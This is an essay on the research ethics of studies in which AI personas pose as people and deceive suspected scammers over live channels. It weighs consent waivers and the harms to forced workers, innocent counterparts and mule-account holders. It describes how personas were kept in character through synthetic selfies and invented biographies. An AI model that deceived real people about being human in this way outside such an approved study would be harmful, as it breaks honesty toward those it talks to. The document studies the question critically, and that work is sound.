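# Research ethics of field experiments in which AI systems deceive real people in conversation

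## What these experiments are and why they use deception

Some researchers who study online crime let an AI system pose as a human and talk to people who have not agreed to take part in a study. Most of those people are suspected scammers or sellers in illicit online markets, and they believe they have found a victim or a customer. The conversations run on live channels, meaning mailboxes, messaging services, forums or phone lines where real people can be reached. These studies are field experiments because they take place where people are going about their own affairs, rather than in a laboratory or simulation. The word "experiment" is used loosely here, since a few of these studies randomly assign people to different AI systems, while others collect whatever conversation they can get.

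In an invented example, researchers set up a WhatsApp account for Carol, a fictional retired school secretary of 61. A stranger texts her to ask whether the vet has seen the dog yet. A language model, working from a page of biography that the researchers prepared, replies as Carol that the sender must have the wrong number and that she hopes the dog is all right. The stranger apologises, says Carol seems kind, and asks where she lives. Two weeks and some eighty messages later, the stranger mentions an uncle who makes good money from cryptocurrency, and the model, still writing as Carol, asks how a person gets started. The researchers now have a transcript, a web address and perhaps a payment account, and the stranger has spent two weeks writing to a language model.

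Carol is a persona, an invented identity. The stranger is called the counterpart, a neutral term, because after one message nobody can tell a scammer from a person who mistyped a phone number. Long before language models could do this, volunteers practiced scambaiting, which means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or to get information.

Some similar studies put no unsuspecting person in the conversation. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) had language models play both scammer and victim in 300 phone-scam dialogues, and models also wrote both sides of the marketplace scam in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026). Other researchers enrol people who know they are in a study. In *Puppeteer*, Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues asked participants to act the scammer against a chatbot victim, and in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues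 (2025) compared AI agents with human operators in a blinded, long-term conversation study.

Police officers also go undercover in chats, but they answer to criminal procedure and want evidence for a case. Commercial operations are harder to distinguish from research. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) evaluated a system that a company had run against email scammers for five months, chiefly to learn the numbers of mule accounts (bank accounts that scammers use to move stolen money). A scammer writing to this system would have noticed no difference from a university experiment. The researchers obtained a copy of the message database under a confidentiality agreement. In their ethics passage, they appeal to U.S. law, industry practice and the sharing of the findings with banks and authorities.

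### Why researchers want live channels

The existing records of long scams are poor. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system called CHATTERBOX to keep up conversations of the Carol kind for weeks. In *Victim as a Service*, they wrote that they knew of no public or private repository of scam transcripts. Other researchers had relied on videos by scambaiters, who favour short, entertaining scams, on interviews with victims after the event, and on cryptocurrency payment traces, which show the losses but not the conversations that led to them.

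That claim is a little too strong, because Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, had already released a collection of exchanges between scammers and human scambaiters. *PreScam* (2026) has since added a dataset of real scam conversations. Complete records of scams that build trust over weeks remain scarce, and they matter because the theft comes late. In the CHATTERBOX conversations that included a cryptocurrency address, it appeared at a median of 74 messages, so a transcript that stops after twenty would usually end before the attempted theft. Invented dialogues are a doubtful substitute because, according to *PreScam*, they often differ from real scams and don't keep up with how quickly scams change.

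A patient human could collect such transcripts, but not many. In the company-run system, conversations in which a scammer replied lasted ten and a half days on average, and one lasted 139 days. Long waits are not a problem for a language model. The model behind CHATTERBOX cost about two dollars a day to run, excluding the cost of human supervision.

Researchers use deception because, they argue, people who know about a study behave differently. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) had an AI system contact suspected job scammers. They argue that disclosing their purpose would have changed the scammers' behaviour and made the data unrepresentative of real scams. This claim is plausible but has little direct evidence, since testing it would mean telling some scammers and not others.

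An accident in one study came close to testing whether telling people beforehand would spoil the experiment. Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, found that their personas sometimes broke character by accusing the counterpart of running a scam or announcing that they were an AI language model. Such replies were the main reason scammers ended conversations. Some scammers carried on regardless, and one insisted that there was no such thing as an AI language model and told the persona to stop being funny. Learning that one is talking to a machine is not the same as learning that one is in a study, but a consent form seems unlikely to keep many more people talking. This is a reason not to tell people beforehand, but whether to tell them afterwards is a separate question.

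### From prepared replies to language models

The first of these experiments used programs that could barely converse. In *Scambaiter*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2014) advertised phones, computers, jewellery and auto parts on the classifieds site Craigslist for 97 days in 2013, pricing them slightly above new goods to deter genuine buyers. Their 1,376 advertisements drew 13,215 first messages that a filter classed as scams. A program answered 8,048 of these with a line or two, such as that the product was still available, and continued each exchange until the scammer sent a fake payment notice or a bogus cheque. The team treated the scammers as human subjects and took the plan through its institution's review process.

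For a study published in 2017, Najmeh Miramirkhani and colleagues talked to 60 technical-support scammers themselves. Pitumpe and Rahmati write that this kind of work gives insights that passive monitoring cannot, but that it does not scale. Outside universities, a few bots were already stalling scammers with canned replies. "Lenny" plays recorded phrases whenever a caller pauses, and Re:Scam, from the online-safety organisation Netsafe, answered scam emails from templates.

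Chen and colleagues introduced language models in the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. They compared two versions of GPT-Neo, a small open model, with a bank of prewritten answers. The models often wrote garbled prose. In the longest conversation, which lasted 23 rounds, the scammer complained of not understanding the emails and gave up after a meaningless one.

Bajaj and Edwards reused that mail server the following spring with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned scammers' addresses to a ChatGPT persona told to be dull, gullible and full of questions, to a second persona that also saw samples of human scambaiting, or to the old prewritten answers. The first persona drew 501 replies, the second 314 and the prewritten answers 276. But the prewritten answers also did far better than they had in 2022, so something other than ChatGPT, perhaps the season, may explain part of the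 rise between the two studies.

The researchers measured success by the number of replies and by "distraction time", the days between a scammer's first and last message. Most research on people tries to take up as little of the participants' time as possible. Here, taking up the scammer's time is part of the purpose, on the reasoning that a scammer who is busy writing to a persona has less time for real victims.

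Larger and longer deployments followed in 2025 and 2026. CHATTERBOX conversed with 568 social media accounts, and LURE, which Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Imitation Game*, engaged 53 sellers of paid video sex chat on Telegram. Pitumpe and Rahmati's deployment was the largest. The table covers the studies that report both how many people or addresses a system wrote to and how many answered.

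| Study | When it ran | Channel | Written to | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | April to July 2013 | Email, via Craigslist | 8,048 | 1,626 (20%) |
| Chen and colleagues | July to August 2022 | Email | 877 | 130 (15%) |
| Bajaj and Edwards | April to May 2023 | Email | 819 | 286 (35%) |
| Siadati and colleagues | 154 days, published 2025 | Email | 2,638 | 1,285 (49%) |
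| Pitumpe and Rahmati | April 2025 to January 2026 | SMS, WhatsApp, Telegram | 7,028 | 1,901 (27%) |

The percentages are a poor guide to how convincing each system was. In Park's experiment, the other party had always written first. Many of the addresses were dead by the time the company's system used them, and Pitumpe and Rahmati could not open a conversation with 1,944 of their numbers. Some replies came from autoresponders. After removing those, Bajaj and Edwards kept 254 of 286 conversations.

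### The ideas an ethics board works with

Research on people ordinarily requires informed consent, which means that the researcher explains what the study involves and the person freely agrees before it starts. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve the plan. The board can also grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers study people without asking them first, if the study meets certain legal conditions.

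A researcher can deceive by statement, when the persona asserts something false, or by omission, when it leaves out something the counterpart would want to know. Park and colleagues did both. Their program falsely offered goods for sale, and its emails linked to an image that secretly recorded the internet address of anyone who opened it.

Deception by omission rarely stays omission for long in a conversation, though people tend to regard it as milder than lying. Once somebody asks "are you a real person?", a persona that stays in character has to lie or change the subject. Spokoyny and colleagues describe their deception as "at least via omission", but one of their personas told a counterpart that it was a 53-year-old software engineer and sent a synthetic selfie. Most of their conversations included some probing about whether the supposed victim was genuine.

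Debriefing means telling people afterwards what really happened and why, and in some studies letting them withdraw their data. Scambaiting researchers have planned to debrief only some of the people they deceive. Chen and colleagues planned to explain the experiment to anyone whose reply suggested they were an innocent person confused by a strange email. Park and colleagues promised information about the study, along with the goods or a refund, to any honest buyer who paid, but none did. Both plans miss innocent people who do nothing to reveal their innocence, such as someone who finds the email odd and deletes it.

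Many waivers require minimal risk, meaning that the likelihood and severity of harm are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. Researchers must therefore decide whose daily life to use for comparison. Pitumpe and Rahmati use the scammer's, arguing that their personas act as real victims do and so expose scammers to nothing they don't already meet in their work. This is reasonable for scammers, but it doesn't cover a person whose number was listed as a scammer's by mistake and who doesn't normally deal with strangers with invented biographies. An argument about minimal risk therefore needs to address separately the people the researchers are looking for and the people they reach by accident.

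These rules are based on two documents. One is the Belmont Report, which a U.S. national commission issued in 1979, after the Tuskegee syphilis study. It rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means keeping harms low and benefits high. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

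The Menlo Report, which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applies these principles to research on computers and networks and adds respect for law and public interest. Under the report, researchers should also consider everyone a study might affect, including third parties they never talk to, such as the owner of a photograph that a scammer has stolen.

The principles conflict here. Respect for persons favours telling the counterpart the truth, but beneficence may favour the study if the knowledge spares future victims. Justice seems harder to apply when the counterpart may be a trafficking victim rather than a well-paid criminal, and Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that human traffickers supply much of the labour behind long investment scams.

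Park and colleagues kept to Craigslist's terms by posting from each account at most once every 48 hours. Pitumpe and Rahmati worked around a WhatsApp policy that stops business accounts from opening conversations with strangers. They asked scammers to have their colleagues write first or to suggest another platform. Both teams had their institutions' approval, so approval alone does not settle how much weight researchers should give a platform's rules.

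### What a safeguard takes away

Every protection for people who may be innocent also changes what a study can find out. Asking for consent is the extreme case, because it protects the counterpart best but would probably end the conversation. Smaller measures also limit a study, but to a lesser degree. For example, Yao and colleagues reviewed every LURE message before it was sent (pre-send review), and they say this kept the experiment small.

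Other safeguards affect which scammers end up in a study. Overpricing a fake listing keeps honest buyers away, but the researchers say it attracts scammers who use bots or do not read closely. More careful scammers may never reply. Chen and colleagues answered only addresses that a trusted source had already identified, and ignored scam emails from unknown senders. This is a sensible way to avoid bothering strangers, but it means that their results describe only scammers whom somebody had already caught.

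Safeguards vary greatly in how much staff time they take and how much data they sacrifice. Explaining the experiment to a confused stranger loses only one conversation, which was useless as data anyway. Reading every message takes staff time in every conversation, and once a reviewer rewrites a reply, the counterpart's answer no longer shows what the AI system could have done alone.

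## Identifying who could be harmed

An ethics board can't weigh a risk until someone has identified who bears it. Spokoyny and colleagues name potential scammers and scam victims as their main stakeholders, and they also consider anyone who writes to the system by mistake. They leave out several people who could be harmed without ever typing a message. They also treat scammers as one group, although some scam under threat of torture.

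### People wrongly taken for offenders

Suppose the stranger who texted Carol about the dog really had mistyped a number. He is a widower, and he keeps writing because Carol is kind to him. He sends a photograph of himself, asks for one of her, suggests switching to an app he finds easier, and mentions after a week that his nephew has made money on Bitcoin. The same things happen in romance-baiting, a scam that uses friendship or romance to draw someone into a fraudulent investment. Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to classify the trust-building techniques in their transcripts. The model labeled 95.7% of conversations as containing friendliness and shared liking, but only 6.7% as containing urgency or scarcity. A reviewer will therefore miss most scams by looking for pressure, and will flag lonely people along with scammers by looking for friendliness.

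In the milder outcome, the widower spends weeks on a friendship with someone who doesn't exist. After the seven-day trial that Gressel and colleagues ran with consenting participants, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That participant had at least agreed to a study and received an explanation when it ended. In the worse outcome, the researchers report the widower's number as a scammer's to a platform, a bank or the police.

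The same mistake can happen when a criminal sends scam emails from a hijacked mailbox and the owner then regains control of it. Phone scammers can also display a number that belongs to someone else, and *Scambait Resources*, an anonymous hobbyist guide, warns readers not to call such numbers because the owner has nothing to do with the scam. The sellers of video sex chat whom LURE found through Telegram advertisements raise a different problem. Yao and colleagues confirmed that these accounts offered an illicit service, but a person can sell an illicit service without cheating the customer.

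Nobody knows how many innocent people these studies have reached. If 95% of the people contacted were offenders, a figure invented for illustration, the expected number of innocent people would be about 3 among LURE's 53 sellers and 28 among CHATTERBOX's 568 accounts. Among 2.5 million contacts, the scale of commercial services such as Apate's, it would be 125,000 if every contact were a different person. If errors in choosing whom to contact are independent, a study of 53 people would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^53) of including at least one innocent person. If 99% were offenders, the expected numbers would fall to about 0.5, 6 and 25,000.

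The result also depends on who is counted. Yao and colleagues had their persona write to 120 accounts and confirmed 53 of them as active sellers. Any mistakes are more likely to be among the other 67. Of the 53, 15 never replied, so the evidence that they were active sellers must come from somewhere other than the conversation.

A study could estimate, with modest effort, what share of the people it contacted were innocent. Before the first conversation, the researchers would write down what counts as proof of offending, such as a request for money or a link to a fake trading site. Afterwards, they would draw a random sample of everyone the system wrote to, including people who never answered. Colleagues who had not run the conversations would label each person in the sample an offender, innocent or unresolved. If their labels are right, the true share of innocent people in the sample lies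 between the share labeled innocent and the share labeled either innocent or unresolved.

For the company-run email system, that range could be wide. Siadati and colleagues report that 466 of its 2,638 engagements produced a mule account. For many of the other 2,172, the evidence that the company was writing to a scammer is that it got the address from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms. The researchers say these sources gave "high confidence" that the addresses belonged to known scammers, but they give no figure. A message in a spam trap is good evidence that somebody used the address for a scam, but weaker evidence of who reads the mail there later.

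Small samples cannot support claims of near-perfect accuracy. If the checkers examine n people and find nobody innocent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the innocent share is roughly 3/n. Finding nobody innocent among 53 people is therefore still compatible with an innocent share above 5%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 people. Researchers who wait for strangers to write first could also ask consenting volunteers to send wrong-number messages, then count how many the reviewers let through. This would show how well the reviewers recognise innocent people, but not how many innocent people write in.

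### Workers who are forced to scam

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. Most of the scam compounds are in the Mekong region of South-East Asia. Recruiters typically promise ordinary jobs, and most workers were deceived about the work, the conditions or both. The office interviewed 19 survivors in 2025 and drew on the accounts of about 45 others. Of the 19, 17 had entered the compounds in 2023 or later. Everyone the office interviewed had suffered or witnessed mistreatment that it considers torture.

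Many of the punishments are for poor results. Survivors told OHCHR that managers tortured low-performing teams in front of the others at morning assemblies. A Sri Lankan survivor said managers held people in water for hours for missing a monthly target. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound, and a Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract promising $200,000 in profit over 18 months. Missed quotas also became debts to the operators. Managers withheld food and threatened workers with sexual violence. A survivor quoted in UN News' *Southeast Asia* was beaten for missing a target of $100,000 a month.

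Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers (115), mainly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers and money launderers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff sent the messages used to find targets and win their trust. One worker described teams of 12 whose leaders answered questions and reported misbehaviour to a "punishment team". Workers faced threats of violence for missing quotas and ran up debts through inflated charges, including, in one case, a fee for breathing the sea air. One family paid $40,000 to get another worker out of Myanmar.

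These interviews are good evidence of how the compounds treat people, but they don't reliably show how many scammers are captives. Gressel and colleagues found participants through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe and well enough to talk. Someone who scams willingly from a flat is unlikely to be recruited this way. The share of captives also varies with the type of scam. Some of CHATTERBOX's counterparts used "alaye", a word by which Nigerian scammers recognise one another, so the South-East Asian figures may not apply to them.

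There is strong evidence that forced workers carry out many long investment scams, and survivors have documented that managers punish low results. A persona that wastes a worker's time might therefore get that worker punished, but this is an inference. There appears to be no documented case of a manager punishing a worker because of a scambaiter.

Scammers lost roughly half an hour per CHATTERBOX conversation, assuming each message took them a minute. The average conversation ran to 44 messages over about eight days, and scammers wrote two-thirds of the messages across the deployment, or about 30 per conversation. Workers in the compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, often by pasting from scripts, and their shifts can exceed 16 hours. Losing half an hour over about a week is unlikely to matter to most of them.

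Time lost to a persona could matter to a worker who is just short of a target. A persona takes up more time than an ordinary stranger who doesn't pay. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep doubting them. The CHATTERBOX personas are designed to be lonely and trusting, and they reply reliably, so the worker has less reason to move on.

A persona might also help a worker, depending on how the quota is measured. The quotas for which survivors gave figures were sums of money, which a persona never pays. But if a manager counted the people a worker had drawn into conversation, a talkative persona would help the worker. Workers usually hand a trusting target to a senior colleague later, as 127 of the 145 insiders told Gressel and colleagues. If the persona then never pays, the loss might fall on the senior colleague, or the colleague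 might blame the worker who supplied the target. The interviews don't show which of these happens.

The risk grows if scambaiting succeeds at scale. Yao and colleagues write that their ultimate goal is to flood criminal networks with bots until the business becomes less profitable. Managers in a compound could respond to falling income by punishing workers long before the owners gave up. An unprofitable compound might stop recruiting, which would spare future captives, but OHCHR reports that operations often restart or move promptly after police raids and replace the released workers with new ones.

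Attempts to help trafficking victims can also endanger them. *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts* (2021), a study of sex trafficking, warns that traffickers may punish people found with anti-trafficking information. Survivors of scam compounds describe surveillance at their workstations, so a persona that asks whether the counterpart is a prisoner, or sends a helpline number, could put that person at risk. Asking for a video call may involve another captive. The survivor quoted by UN News said that the compound used human models for such calls and that they were trafficked as well.

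A transcript can also harm workers after they are released. Charities in Thailand told OHCHR that they had helped 34 survivors whom the authorities had arrested and detained on criminal charges, sometimes for years. In July 2025 a court cleared eight of them. Under the non-punishment principle, which South-East Asian states have accepted in a regional treaty, trafficked people should not be prosecuted for crimes that resulted directly from their trafficking. A researcher who gives police a transcript with a name attached is relying on them to apply that principle.

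Spokoyny and colleagues avoid this last danger by not trying to identify individual scammers, and they conclude that their work should cause no tangible injury even to the scammers. But this anonymity does not protect a worker from a manager who punishes them for a bad week, because the manager already knows who they are. In their ethics discussion, they also write of the scammers that "it is their own agency that brings them to us", although in the same paper they describe the people behind these scams as largely forced labour. Their argument works only for willing scammers, so a board would need a separate one for captives.

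### Willing offenders

Some scammers work in the compounds by choice. "Some people coming out of the compounds are not victims," an anti-trafficking worker told Christianity Today (2024), and Fortune (2025) describes a mix of trafficked and willing labour. The categories overlap, because some people knew they would be committing fraud but not that their employers would lock them in and beat them. Researchers cannot tell from a chat whether a scammer was trafficked or is there willingly. *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026) cites earlier research on trafficked workers who are both exploited and treated as criminals.

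A scammer who is free to leave mostly loses time and suffers the indignity of being fooled. One scambaiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) saw "zero issues" with that, on the grounds that scammers are thieves. An ethics board can't dismiss the harm, because its duties cover offenders who take part in research, but it can reasonably rate it as low. An accurate report that leads to an arrest harms the offender far more, though most people would consider that deserved.

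Yao and colleagues worried that a model might insult the sellers or harm their reputation or well-being, and they ended a conversation when a seller seemed unwilling or uncomfortable. Exposure could seriously harm someone who sells sexual services, whether or not that person also commits fraud.

### People whose faces and names appear

Scammers often use other people's identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that bosses bought phone numbers and identity documents from data brokers, and that workers used them to open social media accounts. The account name in a transcript may therefore belong to a real person who knows nothing about the scam.

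Photographs are just as unreliable. Counterparts sent images or other media in 22.4% of CHATTERBOX conversations, and 48% of the images were selfies. The face might belong to the scammer, a trafficked model or a stranger whose pictures somebody copied, or software might have generated it. A model or stranger is harmed when researchers, or people who receive their data, treat the face as a scammer's. Lawyers advised Yao and colleagues that sellers of adult services often share such pictures publicly and may not regard them as private. That reasoning doesn't cover a woman whose pictures a seller has stolen. The researchers say they saved none of the photographs, which limits the harm to her.

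The researchers' persona can also resemble a real person. An angry counterpart who searches for a persona named Carol may find a real Carol with the same surname in the same town. One participant in *Beyond the Prank* checked that a persona's address was not connected to a real person. Spokoyny and colleagues combined common first names and surnames with large cities and used synthetic selfies. A common name makes it harder to single out one person, though more people share it.

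### Holders of mule accounts

A bank that receives a report of a mule account may freeze it and investigate its holder.

Some of those account holders are captives. Survivors told OHCHR that scam operators had forced them to open bank accounts or hand over the details of existing ones. Experts told the office that such people may permanently lose access to banking. A Thai woman whom the operators had used in this way still faced criminal charges after her rescue. Other account holders may have answered a fake job advertisement or believed that they were helping a partner.

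Nobody knows how many of the 466 engagements that revealed mule accounts exposed account holders who had been deceived or coerced. Reporting an account to the bank protects the next scam victim but exposes the holder. Leaving the account open would not necessarily protect the holder either, since more stolen money would pass through it and make them look more involved. Researchers can reduce the danger by telling the bank that the holder may have been deceived or coerced, and by describing the account as one that a scammer supplied rather than as the scammer's own.

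### Researchers who read the messages

Human review protects counterparts but gives the reviewers unpleasant work. Operators of the company-run system had to review messages before sending them, and the personas sent 9,477 over 154 days, or about 62 a day. LURE's reviewers worked on conversations in which the counterpart might send pictures of private body parts. Much of a long scam is harmless small talk, but the reviewer knows that it serves the scam. When CHATTERBOX stopped responding after one 28-day conversation, the counterpart wrote, "I'm very worried about you." A reviewer has to read that as manipulation while knowing that the writer may be a prisoner.

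These studies don't measure how reading scam messages affects reviewers. The closest precedent is how Gressel and colleagues supported the researchers who interviewed trafficking survivors. They encouraged breaks, held regular debriefings and check-ins, provided access to university mental health services, and let anyone step back without penalty. Listening to first-hand accounts of violence is probably harder than reading scam messages, but the same support would be easy to extend to reviewers.

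Counterparts may also retaliate. *Scambait Resources* mentions scammers who publish a scambaiter's private details or make false emergency calls that send armed police to the person's home. It describes such attacks as rare. Counterparts have less information to use against reviewers who use research accounts and devices that aren't linked to their names.

### Other victims, and the benefits claimed for them

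The main justification for accepting these risks is that the research protects people from scammers. Researchers have measured several steps towards that goal, but they have not measured whether the research protects people.

Conversations in the company-run system lasted ten and a half days on average, but each may have taken little of the scammer's time. Siadati and colleagues counted 9,320 scammer messages across the 1,285 conversations with a reply, or about seven each. At an assumed five minutes per email, a scammer lost little more than half an hour per conversation. It is unknown whether the scammer approached fewer real victims in the meantime. According to *Ethical Scambaiting*, an article from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), 64% of scambaiters say they waste scammers' time, but that figure doesn't show whether doing so protects anyone.

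This uncertainty also applies to the harm to forced workers. If losing half an hour is too little to lower a worker's results, it probably doesn't spare many victims either. If mass deployment does cut the scammers' income, the workers are in greater danger of punishment. A research team therefore can't claim a large benefit from wasting scammers' time while dismissing the harm to forced workers as negligible.

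Reported accounts offer a more direct benefit, since a bank that closes one in time can stop a theft. The count of disclosures is solid. Siadati and colleagues evaluate how often and how quickly scammers gave up account details, how often operators accepted the model's messages, and how long conversations lasted, but they don't count closed accounts or blocked payments. Researchers could ask the banks how many of the accounts were new to them and how much money they stopped. Without such figures, it is unclear whether the 466 disclosures prevented hundreds of thefts or mostly identified accounts the banks already knew about.

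The best-measured benefit is knowledge of scammers' tactics. Spokoyny and colleagues found that scammers asked to move to another platform in 63.4% of conversations and requested a selfie in 20.1%. A bank or messaging service could use such patterns in its warnings. Some of the scambaiters in *Beyond the Prank* also see their work as a way to educate potential victims. Researchers still need to test whether people who receive such warnings lose less money. Spokoyny and colleagues say their evaluation concerns the system's design and feasibility, not what happens to the attackers.

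Potential victims could end up worse off. A worker who has lost time to a persona may press a real victim harder to make up the quota. Scammers who learn to expect bots may demand more photographs and personal details as proof that a target is real, and real victims would then hand over material that can be used against them. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Romance Scams Now's *Scambaiting*, from a group that speaks for scam victims, asserts that scambaiting interferes with active investigations and harms victims. If so, researchers could reduce the interference by checking with investigators before contacting a target.

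The table lists the most severe harms first, and puts the more likely ones first when severity is similar. The ratings are judgements, because no study has measured how often these harms occur. Reading outgoing messages works best against harm caused by their wording, but does little against harm caused by the length of a conversation, a report to a bank or material that the counterpart sends.

| Who is harmed, and how | Likelihood | Severity | Could reading outgoing messages prevent it? |
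| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced worker punished for low results | Low in one conversation, higher with mass deployment; no documented case | Extreme | Rarely; each message may look harmless |
| Forced worker punished because a persona offered help or asked about captivity | Low | Extreme | Yes |
| Coerced or deceived mule loses banking access or faces charges | Moderate if researchers report accounts | High | No, unless reviewers block requests for account details |
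| Innocent counterpart reported as a scammer | Low | High | Partly; a reviewer may notice the mistake first |
| Other scam victims face more pressure or demands for proof | Unknown | Moderate to high | No |
| Person in a stolen photograph or identity treated as a scammer | Low if researchers delete the material, higher if they share it | Moderate | No |
| Real person mistaken for the persona | Low | Moderate | Partly; careful persona design works better |
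| Reviewer distressed by the material | Moderate, depending on the scam | Low to moderate | No; reading is the source of the harm |
| Innocent counterpart deceived or emotionally attached | Low for each contact, but likely to happen to someone in a large study | Low to moderate | Partly; a reviewer can end the conversation |
| Willing offender loses time | Very high | Low | No; this is often the aim |
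| Willing offender insulted by the AI system | Low | Low | Yes |

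## Justifying the deception and obtaining approval

Most of the people who bear these risks never agreed to them. Researchers who deceive someone for weeks therefore need a reason that still holds if that person is a widower who had the wrong number, or a worker whose manager beats people for missing quotas. In the United States, they usually also need an ethics board to waive consent. A study can get this waiver and still be poorly justified, and some people who run these systems don't need anyone's approval.

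### Arguments for deceiving people without consent

Researchers usually begin by arguing that the study would be impossible without deception. This argument may be convincing for some of a study's questions and weak for others. Yao and colleagues wanted to know, among other things, what sellers of video sex chat charge and whether a language model can talk to them without being recognized as a machine. Pinned posts in Telegram channels often list prices, and the researchers were already collecting those posts. Volunteers who had agreed to take part could have judged whether they were talking to a machine. It is harder to find out without deception which payment accounts a seller gives to a customer. Researchers should therefore list their questions and explain why each one requires an unsuspecting person. If only one does, the answer to that question alone has to justify the deception.

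Even if deception is the only way to get an answer, the answer may not be worth having. To show that it is, Spokoyny and colleagues appeal to the public interest, citing an estimate that long investment scams took $75 billion from victims between 2020 and 2024. But the study's benefit depends on how much of such losses it helps prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that losses run at $15 billion a year and warnings based on the study prevent one ten-thousandth of them. That would save $1.5 million a year, which seems easily worth some wasted time. If the warnings prevent nothing, the $75 billion is irrelevant. Researchers could make their claim of public benefit more credible by asking a bank or platform, before the study starts, what it would do differently with the results.

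A further objection, which no amount of money resolves, is that the research benefits future victims and not the person deceived. Boards often approve research that doesn't benefit its participants, but those participants have normally agreed to it. When people haven't agreed, the burden should be small for everyone the study might reach.

The third argument is that the counterpart wrote first. This matters, because someone who writes to a stranger has chosen to have a conversation and can stop at any time. But choosing to talk to a 53-year-old software engineer doesn't mean they agreed to be studied. The contact also wasn't entirely unprompted, since CHATTERBOX's accounts reposted and liked other people's posts to look active. And if the counterpart is a forced worker, they haven't freely chosen to write first.

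Researchers who use outbound contact can't make this argument, but when the counterpart advertises, they can argue that the advertisement invited the contact. LURE's persona, for example, opened by asking sellers how much their services cost. Social scientists have relied on such invitations for decades. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) studied racial discrimination by answering job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, without asking the employers for consent. Each résumé took up a few minutes of an employer's time. LURE's conversations were also short, with a median of three rounds, so the comparison is fair. It's much less fair when a conversation lasts weeks and a mistaken counterpart may come to care about the persona.

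### Has a scammer forfeited a claim to honesty?

Many people feel that someone who lies for a living can't complain about being lied to. The philosopher Tom Sorell gives a more careful defence of scambaiting in *Scambaiting on the Spectrum of Digilantism* (2019). He defines digilantism as punishing supposed wrongdoers by exposing them online, as paedophile hunters do. Scambaiting is a milder form, since it mostly consists of long emails about imaginary money transfers and excuses for late payment. Sorell considers some of it morally permissible because it is often relatively harmless, and because scambaiters have adopted some of their norms for that reason. He accepts that they sometimes go too far.

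Other researchers are less comfortable with scambaiting. In Stuff's *Scambaiting vigilantes more harm than good* (2021), a team that had studied scambaiting communities reported that some reward members for humiliating or harming scammers. University researchers should find this easier to avoid, since they have no audience to entertain and can forbid insults. Sorell's condition of harmlessness is harder to meet when the scammer may be a captive.

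Sorell told The NewsHouse's *Scamming the scammer* that many scammers work in countries that don't effectively prosecute scams. This strengthens the case for private action, which may be all that's left when the police can't act, but it weakens any promise that the researchers' evidence will lead to arrests.

The bigger problem with forfeiture is that it depends on the individual. Someone who lies in order to steal may lose a claim to honesty, but a worker who lies under threat of torture has not, and neither has the widower. Researchers can't tell these people apart in a chat, so they can't know whether the argument applies to the person they are deceiving. The argument also fails for honest sellers of video sex chat, a trade that Yao and colleagues describe as a legal grey area in many countries.

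It is also unclear who is permitted to lie. A robbery victim may lie to the robber to save a wallet, but it doesn't follow that a bystander may lie to the robber for three weeks to conduct research.

Researchers can argue for the deception without claiming that guilty people forfeit their right not to be deceived. They can argue that the research question is important, that studying it requires people who don't suspect the deception, and that the burden is small for anyone they might reach, guilty or not. For the widower, the burden is small only if researchers end the conversation early and don't report him. Researchers will find this hardest to show for forced workers, who risk the most.

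### Applying the US waiver test

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people. Under section 46.116(f), which appears in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a board can waive consent only if it finds and documents that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form;
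4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, wrote in 2013 that review boards "struggle to interpret" the criteria for a full waiver. The Carol study is a useful test case.

**Minimal risk.** If a board compared the risk with the counterpart's own daily life, as Pitumpe and Rahmati do, it could count a further risk of beating as minimal for a worker whom managers already beat regularly. The people in most danger would then get the least protection. The life of an ordinary person in safe surroundings is a better standard. By that standard, a short conversation with Carol is probably minimal risk for the widower, but whether it is for a forced worker depends on the unmeasured risk of punishment. The rule also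 requires additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion. A board may invite outside experts, and someone who has worked with survivors of scam compounds would be a sensible choice here.

The risk assessment has two gaps. The waiver condition covers risks "to the subjects", so it may not cover harm to other people, such as a woman whose photograph a scammer stole. Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research as research risks. If other people later flood scam networks with bots and managers punish their workers as a result, the board does not count that harm, although it counts the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour. Researchers have to weigh these harms themselves.

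**Practicability.** To meet this condition, the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, according to guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). Researchers sometimes think it means only that consent would be hard to get. The hospital also expects a thorough justification when researchers will collect new data, as every study of this kind does. Carol's study could pass if it examines how a scam moves from small talk to a request for money, but it would probably fail if it tests only whether the model sounds human.

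**Identifiable information.** Carol's system needs a phone number to reply, but the researchers don't need it in the transcripts they analyse. A study of mule accounts needs the account numbers because they are its results. Its researchers would have to explain why they need the holders' names as well.

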